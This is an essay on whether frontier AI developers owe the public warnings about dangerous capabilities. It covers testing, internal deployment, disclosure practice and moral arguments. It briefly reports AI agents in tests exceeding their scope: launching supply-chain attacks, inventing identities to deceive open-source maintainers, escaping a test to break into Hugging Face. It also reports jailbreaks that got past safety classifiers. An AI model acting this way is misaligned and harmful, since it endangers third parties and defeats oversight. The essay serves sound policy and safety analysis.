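# Whether frontier AI developers have a duty to warn the public about dangerous capabilities

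## What frontier developers know before anyone else

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. They learn what a new model can do before customers, governments or outside researchers do, sometimes by months. Some of what they learn concerns dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. In ethics and in law, a duty to warn is an obligation to tell people exposed to a danger about it in time for them to act. Whether frontier developers have this duty depends first on what they know and when they learn it.

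### How a developer finds out what a model can do

Developers train a model on a very large body of data and shape it with further training. Because they do not program its abilities individually, they then have to test it to find out what it can do. For dangerous capabilities, they mostly use test suites, expert trials and red-teaming.

A test suite is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a good specimen. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the models of several developers. Its suite has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them METR hired skilled people to do the work and timed them. METR then connects a model to tools that let it act step by step (testers call the combination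 an agent) and gives it six tries at each task. To the results it fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, p(t) is the chance that the agent succeeds at it, and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. METR reports h, the 50% time horizon, which is the value of t at which the agent's chance of success is one half. Because t is human time, a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and an agent may well finish one in much less than two hours.

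Much of the work comes before and after the scored runs. METR's staff first try the model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose its tools and remove spurious failures, a step known as elicitation. After the scored runs, they look for any in which the agent gamed the scoring. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. A model with poor tools will look weaker than it is, so failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than passing is that it has one.

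Expert trials measure how much a model helps people with a task. For its Project Fetch, Anthropic randomly assigned employees to work with or without Claude, its AI model, on getting a robot dog to find and retrieve a beach ball. The task is harmless, but the same design can be used for dangerous ones. One group attempts a difficult step in biology with a model's help, another attempts it without, and the difference between their results is the model's contribution.

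In red-teaming, testers try to get forbidden help out of a model or to defeat its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have given British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers found ways past the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies then used the findings to strengthen the filters.

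### From training to release

Developers tie such results to written rules in a safety framework, a published policy on how the developer tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. These frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that the developer or a regulator sets in advance and at which further safeguards are due. The public usually learns the results from a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers generally publish it when they release the model.

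Before training a model, a frontier developer has already planned the dates, the data and the computing power. Scaling laws, which relate data and computing power to a model's performance, let it estimate how capable the model will be. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) points out that sixteen companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training". A company that keeps this promise should have a view, before training starts, on whether the new model will come near a threshold. Belfield adds that the prediction can fail, so companies also need to watch for surprises during training.

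Developers can track a model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −log p over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports internal log-perplexity values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the company's recent models, which have shown striking abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. But OpenAI concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. Perplexity therefore gives a developer early notice that a stronger model is coming, but little notice of what that model will be able to do. To learn that, the company has to test the trained model and then put it to use.

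### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Charnock and colleagues prefer a narrower definition based on the model's tasks there, which are research, engineering, producing training data and testing other models. Under either definition, release no longer marks a model's first use. Anthropic's staff, for instance, already used Claude Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development.

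The clearest evidence of how far ahead of the public a developer can be comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent about eleven weeks with the company's internal data. Their findings included three recent unreleased models, which they call Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, training ended in July for Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4. When METR published on 5 November, nobody outside Anthropic could use or test any of them without the company's permission.

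Developers' internal use of AI also speeds up their work. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the speedup comes from AI helping the company's own researchers. If the central estimate is right, an outsider who is six months behind today is missing as much progress as one who was a year behind during that earlier period.

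### What the company knows and others do not

Three kinds of private knowledge are worth keeping apart: results on unreleased models, trends across successive models, and observations from use inside the company.

Developers are the first to know how their unreleased models perform on tests. On a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. Anthropic published this result in its August 2026 risk report, and the blogger thezvi reported it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company largely decides whether to publish such results.

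A capability trend is how a measured capability changes from model to model, including models not yet released. No single model's test results show it, so an outsider can read every system card and still misjudge the trend if the newest models are missing. Anthropic tracks its progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmark scores on one scale. In the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, it reported that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR included the unreleased models and got 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is weak evidence, since METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes both figures. Thezvi gives a stronger reason to count the internal models in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks the public models alone still leave room to argue that there was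 a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

Insiders learn some things early by using their models rather than testing them, and this kind of knowledge is the hardest to check. Staff notice where work piles up and form opinions about how much a model helps them. At Anthropic, Claude came to produce so much code that human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

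### One number, month by month

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which shows the delay in some detail. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI R&D as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Anthropic borrowed a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, and reached AL5 in none of it.

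Outsiders had other material in the meantime. Anthropic's February risk report concluded that catastrophic risk from automated R&D was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and accepted that conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since, but found that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave internal figures showing that Claude was writing a growing share of the company's code.

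| 2026 | Inside Anthropic | What an outsider could know |
|---|---|---|
| February to April | Claude leads under 1% of AI R&D in February | The February risk report, which covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6 |
| May | Work records accumulate | METR's doubts about the evidence in that report |
| June | Work records accumulate | Claude writes over 80% of the company's code; no figure for research it leads |
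| July | Training of Model 2 ends | Nothing new on the share of research Claude leads |
| August | Claude leads 26%; about 30,000 agents work at any one time | A new risk report, which covers events up to 15 July |
| September | Training of further unreleased models goes on | From the 17th, the index, with the February and August figures |

The August figure became public within seven weeks, while the February figure took more than six months. An outsider in early September could have guessed the direction of the change from the June figures, but hardly its size. The August risk report was of limited help. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR later compared the risk report's public and private versions and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

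Anthropic may not have seen the "under 1%" figure in February, since it may well have calculated the index's early values much later. The company built the index, a prototype, from Slack messages and other work records, and *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) describes a chart of it that goes back to August 2025. Anthropic certainly had the underlying records in February, and nobody else did.

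The number deserves some caution because Anthropic measured its own work and used its own models to do the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk in having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of any standard method. A model might overstate the AI's contribution or miss human work that left no written record. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure how fast research is moving. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while people do the decisive ones. METR found roughly that in the autumn, when research at Anthropic advanced mainly with AI as an assistant and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

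### Why outside measurement does not close the gap

Independent testers struggle to measure the most capable models, so they reduce the importance of what developers know less than one might hope. METR's time horizons are the most prominent attempt, and since 8 May 2026 they have carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks at which the agent fails as well as tasks at which it succeeds. Once an agent manages most of the hardest tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is long but has little evidence of how long. Understanding AI pointed out in April that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 stretched from 5 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also start to matter. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the results for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for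 earlier models changed less.

Harder tasks would fix the measure, but the results would still come late. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, and it cannot cover every release. In mid-August, its page had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. Even perfect scores for public models would not show how better, unreleased models affect research inside the company that has them.

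Outsiders need access inside a company to learn what its developers know, and METR's stay at Anthropic shows the value and limits of that access. The researchers saw scores for unreleased models, interviewed staff and drew their own conclusions. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

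Insiders don't have a very clear view either. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and then wrote, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that AI speeds up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". A frontier developer has evidence before everyone else, some of it strong and some of it close to office gossip, about dangers that would fall mostly on people outside the company. Does it owe those people a warning, and if so, how good must the evidence be first?

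## What counts as a public warning

To decide whether a developer owes people a warning, one has to know what would count as giving one. Everyday usage is too loose for this, since almost any alarming remark by an AI executive passes for a warning. More strictly, a person or organisation gives a warning by doing four things:

1. naming a danger;
2. reaching people who are exposed to it or can act against it;
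3. speaking early enough for those people to use what they learn;
4. giving enough grounds to be believed.

The warning is public if anyone can read it, even if only some readers can do anything about it.

British agencies gave a fairly clear example of a public warning on 1 December 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then gave organisations advice that included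 taking services off the internet if they don't need to be there, fixing flaws within hours rather than days, and disconnecting old systems that nobody can patch.

The agencies also explained that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that no human defenders watched over the simulated network, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. These caveats make the warning easier to believe because they help readers judge how far to rely on the test. The warning's weak point was its timing, since GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on the market for two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

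How early is early enough depends on the recipient. If a danger arrives on day D and a recipient needs r days to prepare, a warning on day W is early enough when

W + r ≤ D

Someone can update a phone overnight, but a hospital may need a year or more to replace an old records system. An announcement that gives phone owners enough time to act can therefore come too late for a hospital.

The grounds a recipient needs also vary, because precautions differ in cost. Let p be the probability, given the warning, that a loss will occur without a precaution, L the size of the loss that the precaution would prevent, and c its cost. On a simple expected-value view, the precaution is worth taking when

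pL > c

Spending £10,000 to prevent a loss of £1 million is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 1%. Weak evidence can therefore justify a warning that people can act on with little effort, but a warning that would require them to rebuild their systems needs much better evidence.

A statement can meet the four conditions for a public warning without including advice. A programmer who learns of a flaw in her own software, for example, already knows what to do. But most people exposed to AI-assisted attacks don't, and they may find a true and timely statement useless without advice.

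### Statements that resemble warnings

Developers publish a lot about danger without warning anyone in particular. A routine transparency report, such as a system card, covers whatever the tests found, good or bad, so readers have to work out for themselves whether any of it concerns them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes results on cyberattacks, eating disorders, age-restricted goods and the optimisation of training code.

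An incident report describes what has already happened, and it becomes a warning when its publisher adds who might be hit next and why. In August 2026, for example, AISI described how AI agents had misbehaved in its own cyber tests the month before. The main finding of its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, was that 122 attempts at two challenges included 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations.

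A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, whether or not anyone is in danger. For example, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, on 18 August 2026, that it expected AI models to do most security work soon. A warning can be based on a forecast, but it must also give somebody a reason to prepare.

Lobbying differs from a public warning because its purpose is to influence policy. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called their models dangerous and said they needed regulation and independent testing before release. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the companies also wanted to set the terms of their own oversight. Advertising differs too, because its purpose is to sell. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome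 to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Brockman was praising a capability, and his remark gave people no information they could use to protect anything.

These categories describe why someone speaks, so a statement can belong to one of them and also be a warning. A company can describe a real danger in time and with good evidence even if its warning is marketing, as critics charge.

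### Who receives a warning

Every warning has an audience, and different audiences can respond in different ways. Governments can test a model themselves, coordinate defences and sometimes compel a company to act. Other developers can check whether their own models have the same ability and tighten security around them. Organisations in threatened sectors can repair or shield their systems. Members of the public can update their devices and press politicians to act, but they can do little about a flaw in a hospital's database. The risk section of a share prospectus, such as Anthropic's, is addressed to investors.

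A case from the testing of GPT-6 Astra shows why a duty to warn one of these groups does not entail a duty to warn them all. When the security company Irregular evaluated the model before release, Astra found a flaw that let anyone read and change data in a widely used cloud database without logging in. The database's maintainers need every detail because they have to write the fix. A hospital that keeps records in the database cannot write the fix, but it can install it quickly and look for signs of intrusion. Publishing the details before the hospital has done so would help attackers more than it would help patients.

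The reason to warn the maintainers is that they can use the details to prevent harm. That reason doesn't apply to the public, and there is a strong reason not to give the public the details. So a developer can have a duty to tell the maintainers everything and, for the moment, a duty not to tell anyone else the same things. It may still owe the hospital a different warning. The hospital doesn't need to know how one attack works, but it could use the general news that new attacks will soon come faster.

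OpenAI divided its information in this way, a practice known as tiered disclosure. It told the affected maintainers about the flaws its own experts had found in testing but withheld the product names from the public. It also shared its detailed scenarios for biological attacks only with selected outside experts.

### Trends, buried results and threats to humanity

In December 2025, the British government announced AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the length of some cyber tasks AI could do unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. This trend mattered even if no model had crossed a threshold, because if it held, a hospital planning its security three years ahead would have to expect attacks built from tasks over 20 times as long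 as those AI could already do.

A trend line is evidence for a warning, and it becomes a warning when the publisher says what danger the trend points to, roughly when to expect it, and who is at risk, such as a hospital. The government declined to do this, and cautioned in the same announcement that the report was neither a prediction nor an assessment of present real-world risks. A warning doesn't depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold, since a model that has crossed none can still endanger a hospital.

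A result buried in a long document usually fails the second condition. The Astra system card, which has more than fifty charts, reports one such result in section 8.8. AISI tested the model on simulated cyber challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 samples, Astra went outside its task and took malicious actions such as supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other programs depend on. It wrote such code for open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When AISI's instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500.

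OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the seven-point summary published the same day, omits the finding. It includes some unwelcome news, notably that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but on this point it says that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. The volunteers who maintain open-source software were most exposed to the behaviour AISI had seen, and few of them could be expected to read as far as section 8.8 of a system card.

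Others alerted the maintainers. Sarah Gooding, writing for the security company Socket, named them as targets in her headline, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. On 28 September, 25 days after the card appeared, AISI published its own account. It now reported complete supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of Astra's runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra therefore kept to its scope less well than its predecessor in AISI's simulations. The models may have behaved differently because they suspected a simulation, so neither set of tests settles how Astra acts in the world. Still, a maintainer who had read only OpenAI's summary would have had no reason to worry, so OpenAI had disclosed the danger without warning that maintainer of it.

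General statements that AI may threaten humanity reach everyone, but they don't specify what the danger is or when it might arrive, and they often offer little evidence beyond the speaker's position. That position carries some weight, because developers learn a lot before outsiders do. But a hospital manager who believes such a statement still doesn't know how to respond. A legislator has more options, so the statement could be a warning to legislatures if the speaker said which capability was worrying, what the company had observed and how soon it might matter. Another objection comes from Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team. She told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that already exist, such as the military use of AI.

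### "Cannot rule out": the case of GPT-6 Astra

The hardest case is when a company suspects, but isn't sure, that its model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI was in this position in August 2026. Under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

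On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. It first told the news site Axios, which ran the story as *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and then published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August. The public learned what the Critical level meant, that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only the level below it, and that OpenAI was tightening security and pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new rules. OpenAI gave no scores, no examples of anything Astra had done, no release date and no advice for defenders.

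A company says it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a capability level when its tests have failed to show that the model falls short of it. The chance that the model is at that level could be 5% or 90%. The phrase works well inside a company whose staff must assume the worst until tests show otherwise, but less well for outsiders, who need some idea of how likely it is that the model has reached the level. OpenAI called its assessment of Astra preliminary and had not classified the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

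Even so, the statement was a warning to some recipients. Governments could ask to test Astra, and other developers could look for the same ability in their own models. A company's head of security could justify cheap measures, such as faster patching and practice restoring systems from backup, even if the probability of harm was modest. But she could hardly have justified replacing old equipment based on four words and no data.

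On 18 August, OpenAI said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold, but it also said that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. A company's willingness to delay its own work is some evidence that it believes its warning. That evidence is weaker here because OpenAI was also reacting to an incident in July, when its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

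OpenAI published evidence about Astra itself on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which designated the model as Critical. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. It had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, though OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the flaws in training. A test on a newer set of 20 flaws gave stronger evidence, because Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws outside the set. In another test, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-defended browser opened a single file. Recipients now had a description of the danger and concrete results, although OpenAI named no outside evaluator for these tests. Within days, Thailand's national cyber response team responded with *Preparing for Impact* (2026), which told organisations to prepare.

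By then OpenAI had begun the rollout, opening Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promising it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that this order was meant to let businesses deal with their vulnerabilities first, so those businesses got a means of defence along with the news. The system card, also published on 3 September, included the first independent evidence of Astra's abilities. In one set of tests on real software and hardware, which Irregular also reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's results confirm a large jump in ability but leave some doubt about whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of Critical.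 For now, the evidence that it does comes mainly from the company's tests.

Defenders therefore had 27 days between the first statement and the start of the rollout, but only two between the designation and the rollout. The danger did not fully arrive with the rollout, because OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. The time defenders really have is the adaptation window, which runs from a capability's first appearance at a frontier developer to its wide availability. Astra's window may have stayed open for some time after 3 September. Still, the first statement gave defenders the least reason to act, and OpenAI did not show its evidence until the time was nearly gone.

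OpenAI could not have removed that tension by testing more in August, but it could have eased it by advising organisations on precautions. When Haigh gave organisations his list of precautions in December, almost three months after the rollout, he acknowledged that none of them were new. OpenAI could therefore have included much the same list in its 7 August statement without knowing anything more about Astra.

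## The moral arguments for a duty to warn

When OpenAI first spoke about Astra, it could have told organisations which precautions to take. Whether it should have is a moral question. Five arguments support a duty to warn, based on the risk a developer creates, its superior knowledge, the consent of the people at risk, the public's right to govern itself, and the developer's own commitments. They differ on whom a developer must tell and how much, so under one argument a company could owe a hospital a warning but owe the general public nothing.

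Philosophers call a duty pro tanto if it always counts for something but other considerations can outweigh it. A lunch appointment creates such a duty, but the need to help a stranger who collapses on the way to the restaurant outweighs it. A duty to warn can also be outweighed, for instance when attackers would learn something from the warning.

Two imagined cases help separate the arguments. In the first, an engineer has built a dam above a town, and she alone reads the gauge that shows the water pressure inside its wall. One night the pressure passes the level at which, by her calculations, the wall may well fail before morning. She can phone the town. The second case is the same, except that the only person reading the gauge is a passer-by who understands it but had no part in building the dam. Both plainly ought to phone, but for different reasons. Changing one feature of the story at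 a time shows what those reasons are.

### Creating the risk

1. Anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk must take reasonable precautions for them.
2. Warning people is a reasonable precaution if they can use the warning to protect themselves.
3. A frontier developer exposes people to a serious risk when it builds and uses a model with a dangerous capability.
4. Therefore the developer must warn the people who can use the warning to protect themselves.

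In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defends a stronger claim than the first premise. He thinks everyone has a right not to have others expose them to risks to their health or property, although other considerations can override it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes close to accepting the first premise for his own industry. He writes that AI companies should answer for harms they cause "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", in a passage that thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also supports the third premise, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends heavily on what the builders do, including which safeguards they install and how they test them.

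Suppose that whoever phones the town will lose everything they own. The passer-by may then have an excuse for walking on, and he is a hero if he phones anyway. The engineer has no such excuse, because she built the thing that endangers the town. Both face the same loss, so the difference must come from her part in creating the risk.

A developer might reply that it creates very little of the risk, because several companies are building similar models and the danger would be much the same without any one of them. This is less convincing than it sounds. Suppose that five developers each run an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

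1 − (1 − 0.02)^5 ≈ 9.6%

With four developers it would be about 7.8%. Each company therefore adds 1.8 percentage points, which is nearly the whole of its own 2%.

The objection is stronger if the risks overlap, so that an attacker who couldn't get one company's model would do the same damage with another's. But even then, it shows only that the model makes no difference, not that the warning makes none. If a second dam upstream is also about to burst, the engineer's dam may add nothing to the flood, but her phone call would still save the town. Derek Parfit offers another reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no noticeable difference alone. The objection is weakest during the adaptation window, when the leading developer may be the only one with the capability. It has more force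 for a company that reaches the same level a year later, when defenders already know about the capability.

Amodei's account of Anthropic suggests a bolder version of the objection. He writes that he founded the company partly because he believed total AI risk could be lower with it than without it. If he is right, Anthropic may be justified in building its models. But even if the engineer's dam had replaced a much worse one, she would still have to phone a warning when hers was about to fail.

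The other common objection is that somebody else does the harm. On this view, a model that can break into hospital networks hurts nobody until a criminal uses it, and the criminal is to blame. Suppose the dam's wall is sound, but the engineer discovers that anyone with a screwdriver can open the floodgates. A saboteur who opened them would deserve most of the blame for the flood. The engineer would still have to warn the town, because she built the gates and can foresee what someone might do with them. If she said nothing, she would also be to blame.

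*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear operators stay liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and proposes that AI companies stay responsible for misuse in the same way. The comparison is closest when a developer could have stopped the misuse with better safeguards. However, a maker of kitchen knives doesn't have to warn anyone about stabbings, because everybody knows what a knife can do. Similarly, once a dangerous AI capability is common knowledge, its developer still has a duty to provide safeguards but has little left to warn people about.

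### Knowing what others do not

1. Anyone who knows of a grave danger to others, and can greatly reduce it by warning them at modest cost, must warn them if nobody else will.
2. A frontier developer sometimes knows of a grave danger from AI before anyone else does.
3. It can then greatly reduce the danger by giving a warning, at modest cost.
4. Therefore it must then give the warning.

The passer-by has to phone because he has a duty of rescue. Peter Singer made this duty famous in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) with the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A stranger walking past ought to pull the child out, even though it will ruin his clothes. Singer's general principle is that people ought to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. This would require the passer-by to phone even if he lost everything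 he owned by doing so. The argument for warning needs only the weaker claim that a modest sacrifice does not excuse someone from helping.

If the town shows the gauge on a large display in its main square, the passer-by can leave, because his duty depended on being the only one who knew. The engineer probably can't leave, because she has to make sure that people who look at the display understand it.

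Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that people who looked only at what AI could do a few years ago saw something like the latest consumer app, while he and others who took the technology seriously "could see clearly where the exponential was going". Some insiders think their employers withheld such knowledge. Burga (2024) reported in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* that current and former employees of the two companies published a letter warning about the dangers of advanced AI.

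In *On Duties*, Cicero imagines a merchant who brings grain to Rhodes during a famine and knows something the Rhodians don't, that more ships are on their way. If he tells them, the price will fall. The Stoic philosopher Diogenes of Babylon thought the merchant could keep quiet as long as he didn't lie, but his pupil Antipater thought he had to speak. Cicero agrees with Antipater. Many modern readers will side with Diogenes, because traders who study the market seem entitled to profit from what they learn. Far fewer will side with him on another of Cicero's examples, in which a man sells a house that only he knows is unhealthy.

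A frontier developer's training methods are like the merchant's news, valuable to others mainly because they could make money from them. Its knowledge that a model can break into hospitals is like the seller's knowledge of the house's defects. This distinction answers much of the objection that disclosure would hurt the developer competitively, because a useful warning can leave out how the company built the model. The warning covers what the model can do, how soon that will matter and what the evidence is.

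A warning can still hurt the company, because it shows rivals what is possible and may frighten customers and attract regulators' interest. But company leaders have said that they would accept much larger losses. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that Altman is willing to tell investors that safety requires a decision "extremely against your financial interest right now". Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. A company willing to accept such losses can hardly object that a warning would be too damaging. If a warning would ruin the company, its duty of rescue might lapse, but its duty as the creator of the risk would remain, as it does for the engineer.

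A duty to warn is harder to justify when the evidence is uncertain. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That October, Yale University's Budget Lab concluded that AI had not yet caused widespread job losses, the Miami Herald reports. The finding doesn't refute Amodei, because his forecast extends to 2030. But a worker who had acted on his warning at once, say by leaving a good job to retrain, would have made a sacrifice for a danger that was slow to appear.

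A version of the dam case with an unreliable gauge shows how much uncertainty the duty can stand. Suppose that the wall fails on one night in 1,000. The gauge always gives the alarm before a failure, but it also gives a false alarm on 1% of other nights. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the wall will fail, given an alarm, is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

More than nine in ten alarms are therefore false. The engineer should still phone people, because a night on high ground is a minor inconvenience compared with a 9% chance of drowning. But the gauge will give about four alarms a year, and if she reports each one as a certain flood, people will soon ignore her. When she passes on an alarm, she also has a duty to tell them how often past alarms have been right.

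Developers who are uncertain about a danger can still warn the public by stating how strong their evidence is. Uncertainty justifies silence only when no available precaution would be worth taking, or when the harm another false alarm would do to public trust outweighs the good the warning could do.

### Consenting to the risk

1. People on whom others impose a serious risk are entitled to accept it, refuse it or at least object to it.
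2. They cannot do any of these things if they don't know about the risk.
3. Frontier developers impose serious risks on people outside the company.
4. Therefore those people are entitled to know about the risks, and the developers must tell them if they have no other way to find out.

Similarly, a surgeon has to explain the dangers of an operation even to a patient who would certainly agree to it, because the decision belongs to the patient. If the duty to warn is based on consent, it therefore applies even when a warning wouldn't prevent any harm.

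To test this, suppose snow has closed the only road out of the town and nobody can leave before morning. The passer-by now has little reason to phone. The engineer still seems to owe the townspeople the truth, because she risked their lives without asking them, and some of them would want to spend the night with their children. This judgement is less secure than the others, because someone could reasonably think a night of useless terror is worse than ignorance and that the engineer should say nothing.

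The case matters because people often say that the public can do nothing with a warning about AI, although it usually can. People can update their software, question their hospital's managers or vote, and Amodei says he warned about job losses so that policymakers and companies would have the best chance to adapt. Where the public can do nothing, the arguments from risk creation and rescue no longer support a warning. Only the argument from consent does, and it rests on an intuition that not everyone shares.

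A more general objection is that nobody could live by the first premise. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them, and no company can ask eight billion people for permission to train a model. Hansson answers that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Pedestrians accept risks from other people's cars, and in return they can ride in cars and ambulances. AI could meet this standard without individual consent, since the people exposed to AI-assisted attacks may also get new medicines from AI.

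Under Hansson's answer, imposing a risk doesn't require everyone's permission, but there is still a strong reason to disclose it. Pedestrians know roughly how dangerous cars are, so they can judge whether accepting the risk in exchange for the benefits is a good bargain, and press for lower speed limits if it isn't. People can't make that judgment about AI if only the companies know how dangerous their systems are.

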